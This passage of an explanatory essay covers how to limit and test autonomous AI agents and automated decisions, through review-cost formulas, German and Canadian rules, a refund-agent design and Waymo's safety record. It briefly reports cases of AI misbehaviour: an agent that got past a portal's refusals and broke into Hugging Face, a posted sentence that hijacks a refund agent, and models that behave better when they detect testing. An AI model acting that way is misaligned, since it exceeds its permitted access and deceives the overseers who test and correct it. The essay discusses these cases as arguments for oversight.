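| Cost of the review | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Loss from sound decisions overturned | $0.39 | $0.98 |
| Net result of review | $2.83 loss | $66.02 gain |

Reviewing a refund costs $3 but would prevent only 80 cents of loss on average, even if reviewers caught every mistake. Reviewing closures saves more than it costs even if reviewers catch just 4% of the mistakes. The company should still check a sample of refunds, because the error rate could rise unnoticed, and at about 12% reviewing every refund would become worthwhile.

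The formula treats each case separately, so it misses errors that spread from one unreviewed action to the next. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a model that includes them:

T = c(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

Here T is the expected cost per action, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is again the cost of a review, h is the basic expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If β is zero, reviewing everything minimizes T when h is greater than c, and reviewing nothing minimizes it when h is smaller. If errors spread, each extra unreviewed action adds more harm than the last, so reviewing only some actions can minimize T.

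For the refunds, h is 80 cents (2% of $40). If β is 1.5, the value Darapaneni and colleagues use in their illustrations, the company does best by leaving about 92% of refunds unreviewed. They stress that nobody has measured β in a real deployment. Their model also treats reviewed actions as harmless, as if reviewers caught every error and introduced none. Experiments on human review contradict this assumption.

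### What the calculation leaves out

The website pays for the reviews, but the trader bears most of the loss from a wrongful closure. Suppose the company loses only $150 from each one, in commission and the cost of handling the complaint. Review then saves the company $2.10 a case and costs it $3.98. A company that looked only at its own accounts would stop reviewing closures, although review produces a net gain of $66 a case when the traders' losses are included.

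The estimates are also uncertain. Reviewing closures costs more than it saves if the program's error rate is below about 0.11%. Even a trial of 1,000 closures with no mistakes would not establish that the rate is that low. A program that is wrong 0.2% of the time has about a 14% chance of making no mistakes in such a trial, and at that rate review is still worth the money.

Averaging the losses from mistakes can obscure harm that is irreversible. The website can absorb a thousand mistaken refunds because its losses even out. A trader whose business fails after a wrongful closure has no later cases to offset the loss, and compensation a year later may not bring back her customers. If a mistake could kill someone, the result of the calculation depends heavily on the dollar value an analyst puts on a life.

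The formula also leaves out rights. Suppose that giving traders a hearing before closing their accounts cost $80 a case and prevented $70 of losses. By the formula, the hearings would waste $10 a case. But if a trader has a right to answer an accusation of fraud, she has it even when her answer is unlikely to change the result, and saving $10 doesn't entitle the company to ignore that right.

### Why some limits should be fixed

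Darapaneni and colleagues treat legal rights as constraints. For certain decisions about people, no action may go unreviewed, whatever the cost, and the organisation looks for the cheapest arrangement that complies. They expect organisations to lobby against such limits, because each one reduces how much they can save.

Fixed limits also have practical advantages. The people who estimate error rates and losses often work for the organisation that would save money by dropping review, and a small change in either number can reverse the answer. A fixed limit gives them less room to change the answer by adjusting an estimate. Outsiders can also check more easily whether a fixed limit was followed. An inspector could find out in an afternoon whether anyone heard the trader before the closure, but might need months to verify an error rate.

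The disadvantage of fixed limits is that they waste effort on clear cases. If a person has to hear every trader, some hearings will concern frauds so obvious that nothing the trader says could change the decision. Fixed limits therefore suit a short list of decisions where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, or would deny someone a right. Taking a child into care, locking someone up and ending medical treatment are good candidates.

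Even these limits need exceptions for emergencies. A program that stops a radiotherapy machine when the dose runs too high ends a treatment session without human approval, and waiting for approval would be dangerous. The limit should cover the decision to withdraw the patient's treatment altogether, which can wait for a doctor.

### Germany, Canada and ExxonMobil

Under Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority can fully automate an administrative act only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An administrative act is a binding official decision in an individual case, such as granting or refusing a permit. An official has discretion when the law says that she "may" do something, and a margin of assessment when the law leaves it to her to judge whether a condition holds, as when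 an examiner grades an essay. Taxes and social benefits have separate rules.

Officials can apply this test before anyone has measured an error rate, and a department can't get around it with an optimistic estimate. But the test takes no account of the stakes. An authority could automate a refusal that ruins someone if the rule left little enough discretion and the law allowed it, but it couldn't automate a trivial favour that an official "may" grant. Robodebt's averaging left no room for discretion, so only the requirement of legal permission could have stopped a similar scheme.

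Canada's federal government grades each automated decision system by its likely impact. The table combines the rule on human involvement from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* with the current scoring bands.

| Level | Share of possible risk points | Typical effects of the decision | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
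| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Only a person |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | Only a person |

Amendments to the directive in June 2025 aimed to improve transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive also covers systems that only assist an official, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It therefore reaches further than the German ban, which an authority can avoid by having an official make the final decision.

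Departments work out the level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose results they must publish. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about consultation and precautions, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions deducts 15% from its risk score.

Questions about the decision and its impact account for only 60 of the 169 risk points, while questions about data account for 55. A system that scored all 60 of those points but no others would get 36%, which is Level II, and could decide alone. A real system would score some points elsewhere, but perhaps not enough to reach Level III. Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that has investigated less can get a lower score.

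The procedure that Zheng and colleagues describe at ExxonMobil starts with what an agent is able to do, which sets the highest level of permission it can have. There are five levels:

- A1: a person does the work and calls on the agent for single tasks.
- A2: the agent advises, and people carry out every action.
- A3: the agent acts under supervision. Each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other means of limiting the harm.
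- A4: people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual steps.
- A5: people set policies, and the agent runs the operation within them.

Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and they can choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

One of ExxonMobil's systems helps engineers with some 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It is capable of A3, but the company keeps it at A2, partly because engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. The procedure lets a company raise or lower an agent's permission without reassessing its abilities. The procedure's weakness is the word "acceptable", because Zheng and colleagues tie permission to the accountability the organisation is willing to assume. A company could therefore accept a risk that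 falls mostly on other people.

### One flood grant, three answers

Suppose that after a flood an agency may pay up to $5,000 to any small firm that could not otherwise reopen. Six thousand firms apply, and staff would need seven weeks to decide them all. A program can check a firm's registration, read its accounts and repair quotes, and decide in a minute. It made about as many mistakes as the staff did on files from earlier floods. One applicant is a baker who needs $4,000 for an oven and will lose her lease if she isn't trading within a month.

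Under the German rule, the program can't decide the baker's case, because the word "may" in the law gives the agency discretion over whether to pay. The bar applies to approvals as well as refusals, so even the clearest applications have to wait for an official. Legislators could authorise automation and replace the discretion with a fixed entitlement, such as $4,000 for every registered firm in the flood zone with fewer than ten employees. The baker would then get her money at once, but so would firms that could easily have paid for their own repairs, and the program would automatically refuse a struggling firm with ten employees.

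In Canada, a single point could determine whether the program may decide alone. Suppose it scores 90 of the 169 points for risk, or 53%, which is Level III. If the agency earns 61 of the 77 points for precautions, just short of the 80% needed for the deduction, a person has to make every final decision. With 62 points, the deduction lowers the risk score to 45%, which is Level II, and the program can approve and refuse applications alone. Good precautions do reduce risk, but one more point for them hardly justifies removing the official from 6,000 decisions.

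The program can read, plan and use tools to complete a task that people define, so A3 is the highest level available to it under ExxonMobil's procedure. The agency can usually reclaim a mistaken payment, although a firm that has spent the money may need time to repay it. The agency can't easily reverse a refusal once the baker has lost her lease. It could therefore let the program pay clear cases without review and require a person to approve each refusal. A more cautious agency could choose A2, but all 6,000 firms would then have to wait for staff again.

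Paying the clear cases at once is the best of these arrangements. It fits the general preference for having people make serious refusals, and it shortens the wait for the firms left in the queue. If the program pays 4,000 firms immediately, staff can get through the other 2,000 in a little over two weeks, in time for the baker even if her case is difficult. The agency should also check a sample of the first few hundred payments, because a fraudster who learns what the program accepts could send it hundreds of false quotes.

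ExxonMobil's procedure is the most sensible here because it lets an agency treat payments and refusals differently, but it depends on the agency's good judgement. An agency under pressure to save money might decide that automatic refusals were an acceptable risk too, but the German rule would stop it.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a fixed limit on what developers build, as well as on what deployers allow. The paper grades AI agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. As the levels rise, the model chooses which of two paths the program follows, then which tool it uses and how, then which steps it takes and when it stops. At the top is what the paper calls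 a fully autonomous agent, in which the model writes and runs new code.

They examined 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety, using research, surveys, news reports and companies' descriptions of their products. They found that giving the model more control can increase both benefits and risks for efficiency and assistance, and concluded that it increases the risks for safety, security and privacy. They see "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and recommend semi-autonomous systems instead.

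Mitchell and her co-authors' argument about security is their most convincing. At the lower levels of autonomy, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create a security breach that no developer foresaw. Mitchell's team worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the year after the paper appeared.

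In 1980, American computers wrongly reported that the Soviet Union had launched more than 2,000 missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked the report against other warning systems and found that it was false. This false alarm is a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, because a mistake could kill millions and nobody could reverse it. It is a much weaker reason to keep a person involved in low-stakes tasks, such as when an agent writes code to rename photographs.

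The argument also depends on two different definitions of full autonomy. In their introduction, Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale requires only that the model creates and runs new code. Many coding agents already do that, often on a restricted part of a computer, and programmers find them useful. It is therefore hard to maintain that full autonomy has no clear benefit under the broader definition. The conclusion is much more plausible under the narrower definition, but then it doesn't apply to most existing agents.

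The risk from an agent depends on what it can affect as well as on how much it does alone, and Safin and Balta rate the two separately. They describe an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries on an internal dashboard but cannot change any official record. It is highly autonomous, but the worst likely result is a misleading summary. Another system sends formal notices only when an official tells it to. It has very little autonomy, yet one wrong notice could do more damage than a month of bad summaries. Developers could therefore allow much autonomy where an agent can do little harm. Safin and Balta still agree with Mitchell and colleagues that people have fewer chances to correct errors as autonomy rises, and conclude that a more autonomous agent should have less power to act.

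This reply works only if the agent cannot get around its limits. OpenAI had asked the agent that entered the Medicare portal only to research medical spending, which sounds as harmless as summarising legislation. Telling an agent to read and not interfere gives no protection if it is able to interfere. Mitchell and colleagues are right to treat the ability to write and run code as a special danger, because an agent with that ability has more ways around a restriction than one that can only choose from a list of tools.

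Their case justifies a fixed rule that no agent should be able to loosen the limits on its own actions or prevent people from stopping it, but it doesn't justify a ban on every agent that writes and runs its own code. A company could follow that rule and still let an agent write and run code all night on a test machine, provided the machine is actually sealed.

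## How can limits be built in, tested and loosened?

A rule that no agent may loosen its own limits protects people only if those limits work. Engineers can restrict what a machine can do, or they can try to make it recognise what matters morally in a situation and act accordingly. Restrictions are the safer basis because people can test them and they still work when the machine misjudges a situation. Deployers can loosen them as evidence from testing builds up, but that evidence applies only to the version and conditions tested.

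### Operational and functional morality

Wallach and Allen rate machines on their autonomy and their sensitivity to moral considerations, according to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field. Operational morality, in which designers fix the responses in advance, requires little sensitivity from the machine. Once designers can no longer predict what a machine will do, it needs what Wallach, in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, calls functional morality, which means that the machine itself must take moral considerations into account when it selects an action.

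Allen's example from 2011 is an ignition lock that stops a car from starting if it detects too much alcohol on the driver's breath. The lock has operational morality, because its makers decided that drunk people shouldn't drive and built that in. But it can't distinguish between a drunk man driving home from a party and one taking a sick child to hospital. A car with functional morality would have to find out about the child, judge how ill she was, and weigh her need against the danger to everyone else on the road.

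The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh asked Allen why a car should do any of this. If a person takes responsibility for the decision to drive, a simple device may be enough. Machines might need functional morality if people gave them more tasks, but people could decide not to. He also worried that people would trust a machine that seemed moral but often acted badly. Allen replied that many systems already run without human supervision. A driverless delivery van has no passenger to ask, and companies may drop human supervision because it costs more. That prediction about companies is fair, but it gives no reason to think a machine's moral judgement will be good enough.

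Colin Allen's essay, quoted in *Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes*, was about "somewhat autonomous, partly ethically-sensitive machines". He didn't expect machines to match human judgement.

### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

Some sensitivity of this kind is easy to design. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids sucking up ladybirds. It follows a decision tree, a fixed series of questions. The cleaner checks whether something is in its path, then whether it is an animal, and then whether the animal is small enough to suck up. It stops for a ladybird and can alert the owner, who may carry the insect outside. The designer writes a moral or practical reason next to each branch so that other people can see it and disagree.

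The robot cleaner has to recognise a ladybird before it can spare one. Bendel suggests a colour sensor to detect red or yellow, software that measures the spots, and image recognition for the whole insect. He would combine them because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

Bendel admits that his moral assumptions are crude. Some people use a vacuum cleaner to get rid of spiders, and his design would let them. He argues that a household machine can follow its owner's morality, so designers don't have to wait for everyone to agree on ethics. This works in a home, where the choice affects almost nothing but the insects. A bank couldn't use the same argument to defend its card-blocking program, because most of the people the program affects don't own it.

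The ladybird cleaner is still only operationally moral, since a designer chose every branch. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz argues that designers can never add enough branches. Suppose they forbid a robot from taking certain actions. It might then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so they forbid inaction too. Eventually the robot meets a situation in which every option is forbidden. If they tell it to choose whichever option it rates as most useful, it may call for help and wait beside a badly injured man because carrying him to hospital would use too much energy.

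Scheutz concludes that robots need to reason about duties and values roughly as people do. He concedes that nobody yet knows exactly what human moral competence consists of, which makes it hard to build or test.

### The case against moral machines

Engineers have long protected people from dangerous machines without teaching the machines ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, point out that a lift door has a sensor so that it doesn't close on people, and a lawnmower has a guard over its blades. People also keep some machines out of certain places, such as chainsaws out of nurseries. They argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe. Calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

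They also reject the argument that unpredictable machines need morals. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this worries nobody because all it can do is play Go. They also say it is inconsistent to ask people to trust a machine while arguing that it needs morals because it is unpredictable.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe another version of the ignition lock, in which a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what a "good" machine would do, since letting her drive might save her life or kill somebody else. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

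Danielson's lift shows how a physical restriction can prevent a moral dilemma. Its enclosed shaft rules out the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Danielson therefore wants engineers to ask, before they give a machine any autonomy, whether it needs autonomy to do its job well. Surgical robots, for example, improve a surgeon's precision while staying under her control.

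### Where each approach fails

A lift can run in a shaft because it only goes up and down. A driverless taxi has to use streets shared with children and cyclists, so confining it to its own tunnel would stop it from working as a taxi.

Restrictions can also prevent a machine from helping. Scheutz imagines a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home and must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. One morning the patient is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller, but the robot can't reach the supervisor because the connection is down. If the robot follows its rule, it leaves him in pain even though the painkiller would do him no harm.

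Scheutz uses this example to argue for moral reasoning, but a better restriction would solve most of the problem. A pharmacist could load the robot with two doses of a suitable painkiller, which it may give if the supervisor hasn't answered within ten minutes. The robot couldn't give the patient a third dose because it wouldn't have one. This would still go wrong if a neighbour had already given the patient the same painkiller. A robot that could ask the patient about this and understand the answer would be safer than one that only counted doses.

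A robot that relied on its own judgement without a limit on doses would be even more dangerous. It might misunderstand the patient, or a confused patient might persuade it to give him far too much. A machine's moral sensitivity fails when it misreads the situation, when people disagree about what is right, or when someone lies to it to get what they want.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Poulsen, Byford and colleagues all see value in research on moral machines but disagree about how to use them. Adam Poulsen would let such machines make moral choices only in situations people have specified beforehand. A care robot could notice that a patient values company and adapt to this. A surgical robot should have no such freedom, because changing its plan during an operation could injure the patient. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson would keep people in the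 loop where the ethics is disputed.

A good general rule is to let a machine use its moral judgement to stop, ask or call for help, but never to exceed its limits. An ignition lock that stops drunk people from driving could have an emergency button that connects the driver to an operator, who can send an ambulance or unlock the engine at a reduced top speed. The ambulance is probably better for a sick child, but a woman escaping violence may need the car at once. Some drunk drivers would lie to the operator, so the maker would have to compare the crashes those drivers caused with the emergencies the button resolved.

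### Seven limits on a refund agent

Suppose an online shoe shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The shop receives about 400 requests a day, averaging $45 each, or about $18,000 in total.

The shop first defines the agent's task and setting. The agent can refund shoes bought in the last 90 days, and only to the card that paid for them. It can't refuse a refund, close an account or offer compensation. A narrow task is also easier to test, because the shop knows which cases to try.

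The agent's access should be no wider than its task, a principle that security engineers call least privilege. It can open the order a customer is writing about, but not other customers' orders. Its key to the payment system works only for refunds and never for more than the customer paid. The payment system has to enforce these limits itself, and the agent must have no access to the settings, or it could raise its own limit.

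The shop also caps each refund at $100 and total refunds at $2,500 an hour. Refunds average about $750 an hour, so the hourly cap leaves room for a busy Monday.

Each refund then waits four hours before the money leaves the shop, and staff can cancel a mistake with one click during that time. Customers barely notice the delay, since card refunds often take days anyway. The delay only helps if someone looks at the refunds before they go out.

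The agent escalates a request to staff if it is over the limit or outside the 90 days, if the agent would otherwise refuse it, or if the customer mentions an injury. Sixty escalations a day at six minutes each would take six hours of staff time. Escalation can break down when too many cases arrive together. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and so many cars asked at once that the staff fell behind.

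A machine that can't get an answer needs a safe state to fall back to. Stopping is not always safe, because a driverless taxi that stops in the road can block the cars behind it. The refund agent's safe state is to stop paying, keep every request in the queue, and tell customers when a person will reply. Refusing the requests would also protect the shop's money, but at the customers' expense.

Finally, a separate system records each request, decision and amount, and the model version. The agent can add entries but can't change or delete them. After a fault, the shop can use the record to find everyone affected. The record also contains customers' private messages, so the shop has to protect it from thieves as well as from the agent.

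Suppose someone discovers a sentence that makes the agent approve any request, and posts it on social media one evening. Over the next eight hours, 5,000 customers who each bought a $95 pair of shoes send that sentence to the shop, and staff notice when they arrive in the morning.

| Limits in force | Money gone by morning |
|---|---|
| None | $475,000 |
| $100 cap on each refund | $475,000 |
| $2,500 hourly cap as well | About $20,000 |
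| Four-hour delay as well | About $10,000 |
| Automatic stop after two hours at the hourly cap, which also holds waiting refunds | $0 |

The cap on each refund does nothing here because every request is below it. The automatic stop saves the most money, but it also makes honest customers wait while staff sort through the requests. None of these limits would catch 30 customers a day who each used the sentence. They would cost the shop $2,850 a day until staff found them by checking a sample of refunds.

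The agent's ability to understand language is useful within these limits. Suppose a widow wants to return shoes that her husband bought four months ago and never wore. A simple program would reject the return as too late. The agent can recognise why her case is different and pass it to a member of staff with a note. If her story is false, the shop has lost six minutes. If the agent could waive the rule itself, many people would soon make up similar stories.

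### Written rules for AI models

AI developers also write limits in ordinary language and train their models to follow them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them not to take high-stakes actions on their own that the people they work for have forbidden or would forbid if asked. It asks for special caution with destructive actions, and advises that pausing for a person's confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before such an action. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to keep to an agreed scope when they work on their own. The scope can cover spending, side effects and when the model must stop for approval.

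Rules like these can cover situations that no engineer thought to list. No one can program "Don't do anything the customer would be horrified by" into a payment system, but a language model can at least partly interpret it.

However, a written rule only makes a model less likely to do something it is still able to do. Suppose the shop tells its agent not to refund more than $100, and the agent obeys 99.9% of the time. If 50 customers a day ask for more, the agent will break the rule about once every 20 days. A correctly set up cap in the payment system would block all these refunds.

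A model also has to recognize that a rule applies. An agent that reaches a locked page may treat it as a boundary or as a technical fault to work around. The OpenAI agent in the Medicare case got past the portal's refusals. It was running without the usual safeguards, so the case shows what an agent can do when nothing else stops it but doesn't measure how well the published rules work.

Outsiders can interfere with written rules too. The shop's instructions and the customer's email both reach the model as text, so a cleverly worded email can sometimes get the model to ignore the instructions. Developers therefore don't rely on instructions alone. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex has no network access and can change only the files in its workspace.

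### How many clean trials are enough?

People can test a cap by trying to exceed it, but testing a model's judgement takes many more cases. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues that testers don't need to settle whether a language model truly understands morality. It proposes ten criteria for judging a model by its behaviour, including how reliably its choices match accepted moral judgements and whether it accepts correction. This approach is practical, but it requires many test cases because it relies only on behaviour.

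Suppose the shop wants to show that its agent wrongly pays fewer than 1 in 10,000 refunds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n trial refunds with no failures, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 trial refunds with no failures, or about 47,000 if one goes wrong.

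At 400 requests a day, 30,000 trials take 75 days. Somebody also has to check that every refund was right, which takes 1,500 hours at three minutes each. If the checker misses errors, the agent will look better than it is.

The calculation doesn't hold for shared faults. Suppose the agent goes wrong whenever the delivery company's tracking system is down. For such a fault, the shop has observed 75 days, not 30,000 separate trials. If the fault occurred on none of those days, the shop can be confident only that it occurs on fewer than about 4% of days.

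A clean record is also weak evidence about conditions outside the trial. A trial from February to April misses the Christmas rush, and it may end before customers learn which stories get a refund. If the shop starts selling expensive ski boots, it will have no evidence of how the agent handles refunds for them.

A new model version weakens the claim even if nothing else changes, because the record comes from the old version. If the supplier replaces the model every 60 days, and each version handles 24,000 requests in that time, even a perfect record supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 8,000. The shop could never show that the version it was using met its target.

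The shop can recover some of the old evidence by running past requests through the new version. If the two versions disagree on 300 of 30,000 requests, staff can check those in 15 hours. But this comparison will miss mistakes that both versions make, and past emails won't include tricks that people haven't tried yet. Some advanced models can also tell when someone is testing them, so they may behave better in a trial than in actual use.

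### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless taxis have one of the largest public safety records of any machine that acts alone. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculated that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, mostly by Waymo researchers, also found a large reduction over 56.7 million miles.

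The company chose the human benchmark, and comparing its crash reports with police records is difficult because people don't report every minor crash. But serious injuries are hard to overlook, and a gap this wide would remain even if the benchmark were off by a fairly large amount.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker because deaths are rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the 3/n rule again, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million. Waymo had driven less than half that distance, 127 million miles, and had changed its software many times along the way. Regulators could never get this proof before allowing driverless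 cars, because the cars have to drive the miles first. Relying on serious injuries, which are common enough to count, and tracking deaths as the miles add up is more sensible.

Averages can also hide a fault in a specific situation. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 such incidents since the start of the school year, some after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. Waymo's good record on injuries couldn't show that the cars would stop for school buses or that the update had worked.

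Location matters for the same reason. Waymo had driven most of its miles in cities where it rarely snows. A city council in Minnesota could use that record to justify a winter trial with a person in the driving seat, but not to skip the trial.

### How a machine earns more freedom

The shop can let its agent pay small refunds before it has 30,000 clean trials. At first, the agent could propose refunds while staff make every decision. After 3,000 proposals without a serious mistake, the shop can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and it could let the agent pay refunds of up to $20 without approval. Even at that rate, mistakes would cost at most two cents per refund on average. The shop could raise the limit to $100 after 30,000 clean trials. But the agent would reach 3,000 proposals in about eight days, so the shop should also set a minimum period, such as two months,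 to include a sale and a few bad days for deliveries.

An international group of more than 100 contributors, including researchers, AI companies and government institutes, reached a similar view after a meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. Their report recommends setting the tests an agent must pass according to how autonomous and capable it is and how sensitive its work is, and repeating the assessment while the agent is in use. The report describes, for example, an AWS scheme that starts agents under compulsory human oversight and automatically reduces their autonomy after a security problem.

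The automatic reduction matters because managers find it easier to loosen limits than to tighten them. Once the shop has moved its refund staff to other jobs, managers may not bring them back after a bad week. The shop should therefore decide in advance what will reduce the agent's freedom. For example, two wrong payments in a month could return it to a $20 limit, and any attempt to open another customer's order could return it to making proposals. A new model version should also start at a lower limit until it has passed its own tests.

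The evidence should be about the limit the shop wants to loosen. A perfect record on $20 refunds is a reason to consider allowing $50 refunds, but not to let the agent change prices. Fraudsters may also ignore an agent that can pay only $20 but target it once it can pay $500.

The shop also has to count the mistakes that its limits caught. Suppose the agent handled 30,000 requests and no wrong payments went out, but staff cancelled 12 of its refunds during the four-hour delay and the payment system blocked three more. The agent still made 15 mistakes, or one in every 2,000 requests. If the shop removed the delay because no wrong payments had gone out, it would start to pay wrong refunds like the 12 that staff cancelled.

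## Who sets the limits, and who answers when they fail?

The organisation that deploys a machine usually sets its limits. Loosening them saves the organisation money on human review, but other people suffer the effects of many of the mistakes. When a limit fails, a company can often be held legally liable for an injury, but the law offers much less to someone who has lost money, work or access. The blame may fall on an employee who had little chance of preventing the mistake.

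### A threshold that suits the bank

Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day and has to choose the fraud score at which its program blocks a payment. Each fraud that gets through costs the bank $400 in refunds. Each legitimate payment blocked costs the bank $3 in lost fees and phone calls, and costs the customer $20 on average. Most customers use another card, but a few miss the last train home.

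| Blocks at a score of | Honest payments blocked | Frauds missed | Cost to the bank | Cost to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5,000 | 100 | $55,000 | $100,000 | $155,000 |
| 75 | 1,500 | 160 | $68,500 | $30,000 | $98,500 |
| 90 | 300 | 350 | $140,900 | $6,000 | $146,900 |

The bank's own costs are lowest at a threshold of 60. Raising the threshold to 75 would cost the bank another $13,500 a day and save its customers $70,000. A careful, honest manager could still choose 60, because the customers' $20 doesn't appear in the bank's accounts. The marketplace that could save money by ending its reviews of account closures had the same problem.

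The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that anyone analysing a risk should identify who is exposed to it, who may benefit and who decides. When a bank's software blocks card payments, the bank decides and benefits, and the cardholder is exposed. She could move to another bank, which gives hers some reason to avoid blocking honest payments, but she can't easily find out which banks block the fewest. A job applicant or a benefit claimant usually can't go elsewhere.

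A regulator could correct the bank's incentive without choosing the threshold. If the bank owed a customer just $4 for each wrong block, a threshold of 75 would become its cheapest option. But the bank would then have a reason to deny that blocks were wrong, so someone else would have to settle disputes.

### The responsibility gap

Making the bank pay assumes that it is responsible for what its program does. Some philosophers doubt that anyone is responsible when a machine learns for itself. They use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that no person can fairly be held responsible for because a machine's choice caused it.

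In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product, the instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

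This division breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines lifts that keep adjusting to the traffic in an office building. One leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Better programming wouldn't remove the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

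Matthias considers having an expert check the machine's work, but thinks this often defeats the purpose. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If every such place had an expert to check the diagnoses, nobody would need the program. He also thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so societies have to deal with the gap in their morals and laws.

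However, people can control an outcome without being able to predict each step towards it. The lift company could have added a simple rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, even if the learning program would have sent it elsewhere. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. His argument works best for machines on which nobody could have set a useful limit, a much smaller group than learning machines in general.

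Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and he asks whom a court should try.

- The programmers are not at fault if they warned the army of the risk, or if the aircraft learned from experience to do something they hadn't intended. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
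- The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an officer does when she fires artillery. But the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish her for its choice.
- The machine can't be responsible unless people can punish it, and punishment requires an ability to suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who aren't fully responsible for their choices but aren't fully under their commanders' control either. He holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for every death, and concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

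Sparrow's argument is about machines that act for reasons of their own. He accepts that the weapons of his day were more like other long-range weapons that can go astray, for which the commander remains responsible. A program that calculates a fraud score is even less like the machines he describes. AI agents are harder to classify, because they choose their own means to an end. Still, the staff who ran OpenAI's agent without its usual safeguards could not say that the agent made that decision.

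### Ways to answer the argument

People want different things when they ask who is responsible. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes five possible gaps, drawn from a European Commission report on driverless cars. There may be nobody to explain a harm publicly, nobody to blame for it, nobody to pay for it, nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody who tries to become the kind of person who takes responsibility.

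Suppose a bank's learning program strands a traveller, although the bank tested it well and set sensible limits. The bank can still explain what happened, pay for her hotel and change the program. The only thing that may be missing is someone who deserves blame. People already accept this in other accidents. Matthias mentions a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and says society bears the cost without blaming anyone.

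One reply to Matthias is that people are responsible because they decided to deploy the program. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman argue in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017) that any gap in responsibility would come from people's decisions, not from complex technology. People would have chosen to trust a learning program without knowing how it would behave, and to do without rules about who answers for it. Similarly, a manager who decides an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. This reply establishes who is responsible for taking the risk, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to take it, because a hospital may be right to use a program that saves many patients and harms a few.

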